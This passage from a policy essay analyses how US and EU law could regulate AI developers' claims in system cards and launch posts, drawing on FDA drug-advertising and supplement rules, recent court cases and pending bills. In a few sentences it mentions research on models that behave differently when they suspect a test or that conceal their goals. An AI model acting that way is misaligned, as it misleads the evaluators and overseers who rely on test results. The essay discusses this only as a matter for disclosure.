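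Courts trust disclaimers more than the FDA does. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), an appeals court told the FDA to consider them before banning health claims for dietary supplements. Suppose a developer writes that its model scored 80 percent on questions it may have seen in training. A regulator would probably lose in court if it tried to ban the score altogether, but it could require the caveat and object to a headline that the caveat contradicts.

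The ban on promoting unapproved uses of a drug is defended as protecting the approval process. A ban on promoting uses of an AI model that the developer's reference document leaves out could not be defended that way. It is easier to justify as a disclosure requirement, since the developer could always comply by adding the use to the document.

### A required limitations box

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the closest current test of a disclosure rule for AI. The California law requires developers to summarize their training data and lists 12 topics for the summaries, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead of suing, as Sokhansanj notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*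 (2026).

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he considered the summaries required by the law likely to be commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use them. He applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for the government to meet than the *Zauderer* test. But he found too little evidence in the record to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed, and wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning.

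xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It argues that mere "consumer curiosity" cannot justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). A group of AI researchers gave the court a better reason than curiosity. Their brief, which MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes, points out that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, so a buyer may need the information to judge a score. The judges heard the case on November 18, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. They had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI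 companies to reveal their training data?*.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger most AI disclosure laws. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, an opponent of the suit rates its chances of success as "probably pretty low", but he was campaigning for California's side.

A box listing a model's measured failures is in some ways easier to defend than a training-data summary, because it bears more directly on a buyer's decision. The Ninth Circuit's November 9 ruling on two California climate laws, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, also helps the case for such a box. The court declined to block a rule requiring large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. The majority wrote that these figures "function like product warnings in capital markets", as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting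 to Proceed* (2026) reports. Similarly, how often a model's output includes invented facts is a fact about the company's own product.

The same court blocked the part of the law covering emissions by suppliers and customers, because these emissions depend on what other companies do and the estimates are unreliable. A rule requiring a developer to publish the failure rates of every fine-tuned version that others build might be blocked for similar reasons.

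Whether a limitations box survived a court challenge could depend on its design. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule that a health warning fill 20 percent of each soda advertisement, because the evidence suggested that 10 percent would be enough. It has also rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that portray a product as harmful than of those that explain how it works. In the sample summary for Claude Fable 5.2, "3.1% of scenarios" is therefore easier to defend in court than the all-caps heading above it, which is an interpretation of one test that Anthropic could reasonably dispute.

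Evidence that a box helps people would also matter. In the climate case, the judges credited studies that found similar reporting had cut emissions by 7 or 8 percent. They rejected California's separate argument that it was preventing deception, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A legislature defending an AI box today could cite the drug facts box trials and the audits of unsupported claims, but it could not cite any experiment in which a label helped people choose a model.

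### A required statement about speculative risk

If a state required every developer to publish an estimate of the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe, courts in the Ninth Circuit would probably apply strict scrutiny and strike the rule down.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The court considered the reports noncommercial speech on politically charged subjects and found that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could still require companies to publish their existing content policies. In another 2024 case, the same court blocked a requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because companies would have had to give opinions on what content was harmful.

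The November climate ruling is the closest precedent. The second law it considered required companies to report how climate change might affect their finances. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, reports that all three judges thought this law would probably fail because it demanded "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject. Morrison Foerster adds that companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. A forecast of AI catastrophe is at least as uncertain, and people disagree about it as strongly.

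SB 53's required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments fall between these examples. California could argue that the summaries concern the developer's own product, that they follow the developer's own framework, and that the state does not dictate their conclusions. A developer could answer that the law still requires it to assess a disputed danger, in a category the legislature defined, and publish its opinion. The November climate ruling makes the developer's argument a serious one, although the ruling is preliminary and a larger panel of the court could still rehear the case.

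A legislature can avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to report what they did instead of what they think will happen. "Four specialists made 200 attempts with the filters removed, and all failed" is a factual report, while "Catastrophic risk is low" is a judgment. The state can also test models itself and publish its own opinion, which does not compel anyone else to speak. It can also require confidential reports. Pao and colleagues report that New York will require summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months and that regulators will not publish them. A court might still reject a requirement to report to an agency, since the social media companies in *X Corp.* also reported to the state.

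### Is a system card commercial speech?

Whether a system card is commercial speech determines which test applies to most of these rules. Supreme Court precedent favors treating it as commercial. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) concerned pamphlets that a condom maker sent through the mail. One was eight pages of information about venereal disease and mentioned the company only at the bottom of the last page. The Court still considered it commercial speech, looking at whether the pamphlets were advertisements, whether they referred to a product, and whether the company had an economic motive for mailing them. A developer publishes a system card on the day it starts selling the model, names the product throughout, and often compares it with rivals. Its launch post refers buyers to the card for the full results.

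A system card can be defended as scientific speech because it describes experiments, reports failures and addresses questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the appeals court in New York dismissed a false-advertising suit over a journal article comparing treatments for premature babies' lungs, even though the maker of one treatment had sponsored the study. The court held that judges should not decide whether a scientific conclusion is false if the authors describe their data and methods accurately and experts legitimately disagree. That protection would not cover invented data. It also doesn't fit a system card perfectly, because the *ONY* article had been peer-reviewed.

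A developer could also argue that a system card is not advertising when the law requires it. Pao and colleagues note that New York will accept a system card as its required transparency report. But Bernal and the judges in the climate case treated compelled facts as commercial speech when those facts helped people make purchases or investments, so a legal duty to publish a card would not by itself rule out treating it as commercial speech.

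A card can contain both commercial and scientific speech, and a developer cannot make a sales claim immune from regulation by putting it in a research report. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), a company sold housewares at demonstrations in college dormitories and argued that its presentations also taught home economics. The Supreme Court treated the sales pitch as commercial speech because the company could have done the selling and the teaching separately. A court could similarly treat a card's benchmark table as commercial and its discussion of whether a model might conceal its goals as science. This is a further reason to split the card into a reference document and a technical report.

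### Europe's ban on drug advertising

The European Union bars companies from advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows them to advertise to health professionals. That ban would be very hard to defend in the United States, where the Supreme Court, in *Virginia Pharmacy* and *Western States*, rejected keeping people ignorant of lawful products for their own good. European law also protects freedom of expression, but European courts give legislatures more room to restrict advertising to protect health. The AI Act can therefore require developers to assess uncertain risks without having to meet the U.S. tests of *Zauderer* or strict scrutiny.

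European law still has to separate information from promotion. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled on a case in which a drug company, MSD, had put its packaging and patient leaflets on a public website. A rival, Merckle, called this illegal advertising. The court held that a company may post a faithful and complete copy of the approved text for people who seek it out, but that selecting or rewriting parts of it may turn the page into an advertisement. European regulators could not apply that rule to a system card, because the developer has no approved text to copy.

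## The argument for drug-style rules, premise by premise

A rule on AI documentation could survive a First Amendment challenge and still do more harm than good. The argument for adopting one has five premises:

1. Buyers cannot check developers' claims themselves.
2. Bad claims do harm that present law does not prevent.
3. Someone can write a usable standard of evidence.
4. A regulator can apply that standard at the speed of AI releases.
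5. The rules would add more reliable information than they suppress.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. But each is a matter of degree, and the less burdensome a rule is, the less strongly the premises need to hold to justify it.

### Approving products and regulating claims

Most writers who compare AI with drugs want a regulator to approve both the product and the company's claims about it. The best-known early proposal, *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017), argued that companies should not sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency finds them safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer, also described a milder power the agency could have, to require companies to disclose how an algorithm works, how effective it is and which errors it is most likely to make.

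*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares general-purpose models with the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest, and recommends that developers prove their case to a regulator before selling a model. It separately recommends mandatory model cards that include an evaluation of capabilities and a risk assessment.

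The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful form of regulation, because companies have the most reason to cooperate while they are waiting for permission to sell. But it concludes that documentation requirements alone would be a large improvement, partly because they would leave records for later investigations.

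Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the most careful account of what would not transfer from drug regulation to AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the company, can see that tests are taking place, and knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. With AI, many people can modify a model after release, tests may miss dangers that nobody has imagined, and a small lab might build a model without the regulator knowing. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, though regulators could learn from lighter rules first.

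Several of these problems are smaller if the regulator examines only claims. A published claim usually names the model and the company, and a developer that hides a model isn't advertising it. But some of the arguments for approval are also weaker. Tutt's examples of failure include a fatal crash involving a car on autopilot and software that labeled photos of Black people as gorillas. More accurate documentation would not have fixed either system, so evidence that algorithms are dangerous only weakly supports regulating how companies describe them.

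### Whether buyers can check the claims

Tutt argues that buyers can easily judge most products, but that expert review is more useful for opaque and complex ones. Drugs clearly fit that description, since no patient can rerun a clinical trial. AI models fit it less clearly, because their buyers have quicker and cheaper ways to check them than drug buyers have ever had. A customer can try a model on its own work, and firms such as Artificial Analysis test leading models soon after release and publish the results.

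Cheap testing works best for common failures, however. Suppose a law firm tries a model on 200 documents and finds no invented citations. Under the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. If the firm produces 10,000 documents a year, 150 of them would be faulty at that rate. Outside testers also can't see the developer's unpublished results.

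The people a model affects often cannot test it. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and insurers buy AI systems and use them on people who may not know about it and cannot opt out. A job applicant has no way to check whether the software that rejected her performs as its developer claimed.

Buyers therefore need little help checking claims about everyday ability, but a lot of help checking claims about rare failures, safety and unpublished internal results. A regulator with a small budget could leave customers and rivals to check most coding scores.

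### Whether present law leaves harm unprevented

In *The Problem with AI Licensing*, the R Street Institute points out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software and computers. It has relied on court-made law, consumer protection, competition, and rules for particular applications such as medical devices. The FTC, state attorneys general and investors are already using those tools in their cases over AI.

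Tutt replies that lawsuits and damaged reputations correct companies too slowly when a harm is severe but rare, or builds up over years, and that such harm is often hard to trace to an algorithm. The AI Now Institute adds that the largest technology companies can treat fines as a routine business expense. Under current law, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and outside health care no US law requires developers to list their models' ordinary failures.

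Nobody has shown how much harm those gaps allow. No misleading model card has caused a disaster like the poisonings that prompted the 1938 drug law. The Evolv case, in which a weapons scanner missed a knife, shows that overstated claims about AI can matter a great deal, but it is one case about one kind of product. Data is lacking partly because no one collects it. That is a reason to start collecting it and to adopt inexpensive rules, but it would not justify a system as expensive as drug licensing.

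### Whether anyone can write a usable standard

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for federal regulation, objects that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Carpenter and Ezell similarly worry that nobody can say how likely the possible harms of advanced AI are, because those harms are partly unknown, whereas drug reviewers can attach probabilities to known side effects.

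Both objections are strong arguments against requiring developers to certify that a model is safe. A rule about claims is less demanding, because the evidence only has to support the claim. A developer does not need a general theory of AI risk to document a benchmark score or a search for a dangerous ability.

The AI Now Institute objected in 2024 that developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. That is less true now that developers publish long tables of benchmark scores and advertise their models for particular uses.

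A clear standard can still be hard to meet. Tutt suggests that a self-driving car should have to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate on American roads in 2012. A company would have to drive its cars about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to show this. A company that cannot afford that could report the miles its cars have driven and make a more modest claim, as the court told POM Wonderful to do.

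### Whether a regulator can keep up

The Cato Institute argues that the White House has already created an "FDA for AI" in practice, through the model evaluations that a 2026 executive order set up. Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato complains that the standards behind these decisions were obscure. This is a serious warning about approving models, but it has less bearing on a rule that lets a developer release its model on schedule and has a regulator check the claims afterward.

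Checking afterward may come too late. If letters about AI claims took as long as the FDA's letters about drug advertising once did, the developer would often have replaced the model before the letter arrived. Regulators also lose leverage once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

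The workload is manageable. The 11 major developers that Baack and colleagues studied announced fewer than three models a week in 2025, far fewer than the number of drug advertisements the FDA receives. A small staff could read every launch post from these companies the day it appeared and ask for the evidence behind one or two claims, but it could not rerun most of the tests. Speed is therefore a decisive objection to detailed review before release, but not to quick checks of a sample of claims.

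### Whether developers would say less

Much of what readers know about models' failures comes from what developers volunteer, as in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. If every sentence in a system card could lead to a penalty, company lawyers would have good reason to cut the passages that describe failures.

Nobody has tested this for AI, but there is some evidence from company finance. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, found that companies disclosed less after shareholders had sued them over their disclosures. Companies also seem to disclose more when the legal risk falls. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that carry proper warnings, and Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies then published more forecasts. Both studies concern lawsuits by investors,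 whose lawyers sue more readily than a regulator does.

Losing some of this information would not hurt readers. Suppose a new rule covered the claims in Mahule's audit, and developers dropped the 20 percent that were unsubstantiated and half of the 42 percent in the middle grade, then documented the other half properly. Of every 100 claims, 59 would remain, all well supported, compared with 38 well-supported claims before the rule. Most readers would be better off, but they would be worse off if developers instead removed reports of failures and kept the favorable claims.

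A legislature could reduce that danger by demanding strong evidence for favorable claims and being lenient about failures that a developer reports in good faith, even if the report turns out to be partly wrong. Drug rules are similar in that a company can report a side effect to the FDA without admitting that its drug caused it. A list of required contents would also help, because a developer could not quietly omit an item on it. Without both protections, this is probably the weakest of the five premises.

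### Labels without approval

The most serious objection to the whole comparison is that a drug label is reliable because of the approval behind it. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the label draws on experiments the FDA required, and a regulator without a veto has much less power to make companies run good tests. American drug law before 1938 somewhat supports this view. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts the case of Clark Stanley, who sold a snake-oil liniment. Federal chemists tested it in 1916, ten years after Congress passed the first labeling law, and found mostly mineral oil, for which Stanley was fined $20.

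Dietary supplements are a more recent test. Since 1994, their makers have been allowed to claim without approval that a product affects the structure or function of the body, for example that it "supports heart health". They may not claim that it treats a disease. They must have evidence that the claim is true, but they do not have to send it to the FDA. They must notify the agency within 30 days of first using the claim and print a disclaimer stating that the agency has not evaluated it.

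The results have been poor. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published *Dietary Supplements*, a review of 127 products sold for weight loss or immune support. Twenty percent of the labels carried prohibited disease claims, and 7 percent lacked the disclaimer. The studies companies supplied as evidence often fell short of the FDA's recommendations, and the agency could not easily tell which companies had sent the required notices.

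*Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US* (Assadourian et al., 2023) examined the labels of 2,819 products. About three quarters made a health claim, and four fifths of those made only claims that need no approval. Many labels referred to the heart, although large trials of ordinary fish oil supplements had mostly found no clear reduction in heart attacks and strokes. By contrast, Amarin had to go to court before it could tell doctors about a trial of its fish-oil drug.

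Even simple facts about contents were often wrong. Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested 25 melatonin gummies in *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US* and found that 22 were inaccurately labeled. The gummies that contained any melatonin had between 74 and 347 percent of the stated amount. The disclaimer does not make up for this. Kesselheim and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on it in *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues* and found that it does not reliably tell consumers what it is meant to.

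Weight loss and immune support are notorious parts of the supplement market, so these figures may overstate the problem for supplements overall. They also can't show whether labels were better or worse before 1994. Still, they are a clear reason to avoid one design for AI, where a developer keeps its evidence private, sends a regulator a notice that nobody checks, and adds a disclaimer that results may vary.

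The supplement rules are not evidence that only approval works, because they omit two less burdensome safeguards. Makers do not have to publish their evidence beside the claim, and no one routinely checks a sample of claims. Both safeguards would be more effective for AI than for supplements, because a rival can rerun a public benchmark, while it is hard to imagine a test that "supports immune health" could fail. AI developers also use vague phrases such as "advanced reasoning", and a rule that let these pass without evidence would repeat the supplement rules' mistake.

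### Four designs

A legislature could choose among four designs, or combine them.

| Design | Cost | Speed | Ways to evade it | Small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to have evidence for claims | Low. Developers mostly need to keep and publish records of tests they already run | No delay at launch, but a false claim may stay up for months | Make vaguer claims | Light. Someone who uploads a model and claims nothing owes nothing |
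| A standard format with limitations first | Moderate. Developers must run some tests they would rather skip | Little delay if the required tests are automated | List a mild failure first, or describe a bad one vaguely | Heavier, because the cost is the same for a small release as for a large one |
| Filing at first use, with corrective letters | Low for developers, higher for the government, which needs staff to read the filings | Filing takes minutes, but a letter may take weeks or months | Make the claim in a sales call or leave it unfiled | Light for companies, but a letter can't reach an anonymous uploader |
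| Approval of the text before release | High for both sides | A delay for every release and every revision | Make the claim somewhere other than the approved text | Severe. Some would stop releasing models, or release them abroad |

The duty to have evidence is close to what the FTC already requires. The main changes would be publishing the evidence with the claim and adding a penalty for a first violation. The duty doesn't address omissions that fall short of deception, and it encourages vague claims, so on its own it would leave the safety results that Simula complained about unchanged. A standard format fixes that weakness, but without a duty of evidence it could produce documents as tidy and unreliable as a supplement label. The two designs work much better together than separately. Filing adds speed and a permanent record, provided someone reads the filings.

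Requiring approval of the text would in theory give readers the most assurance, but a reviewer who could not rerun the tests would mostly be checking the wording. The OxyContin label shows that an approved sentence can still lack evidence. Approval would also be the hardest design to defend in court. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for taking approval of advanced models seriously, but lists groundwork that governments should pursue first.

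Small developers would need some relief under any design beyond the first. Suppose the required tests and paperwork cost $20,000 per release. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay that, but a two-person team giving away a modified model might stop publishing. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. For open-weight models, a legislature could go further and apply the format only to developers that sell the model or a service built on it. Large companies also release open weights, sometimes to attract customers to their other products, so the legislature would have to cover them too.

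### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a standard format among the federal proposals pending in December 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' summary includes model cards among the duties the bill would create.

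The July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), calls the document a transparency report. A developer would have to publish it before or at release, with contents much like those in California's law. The report would also have to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would be useful because software could then compare thousands of reports, but the bill does not require developers to report benchmark scores or ordinary failures, which most buyers would want to compare.

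The bill bans developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements or giving a false impression in the report, with a good-faith exception like California's. The ban is broader than California's because it covers intended uses as well as catastrophic risk. But it is also narrower because it applies only to the report, so a developer could publish a false coding score in a launch post without violating the ban. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If a court treated a false statement left online for 30 days as a continuing violation, the developer could owe $30 million.

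The bill's audits and outside assessments concern catastrophic risk and apply only to larger companies. The twice-yearly assessments, for example, apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Most small developers would be exempt even from the transparency report, because the bill uses the same computing threshold as California. But that threshold counts the computing used in the original training, so it might cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large open-weight model.

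Lori Trahan, one of the Democratic sponsors, has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that her version sets no binding federal safety standards, and also describes two other proposals. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, backed by civil penalties, but does not mention evidence for performance claims. Transformer reports that the proposal too is closest to a standard format, with government evaluators inside the companies.

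Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026) had also favored placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. His bill is closest to the fourth design, but the government would approve the model itself. Unless the government also reviewed the system card and the launch post, a developer could get a model approved and then exaggerate what it can do.
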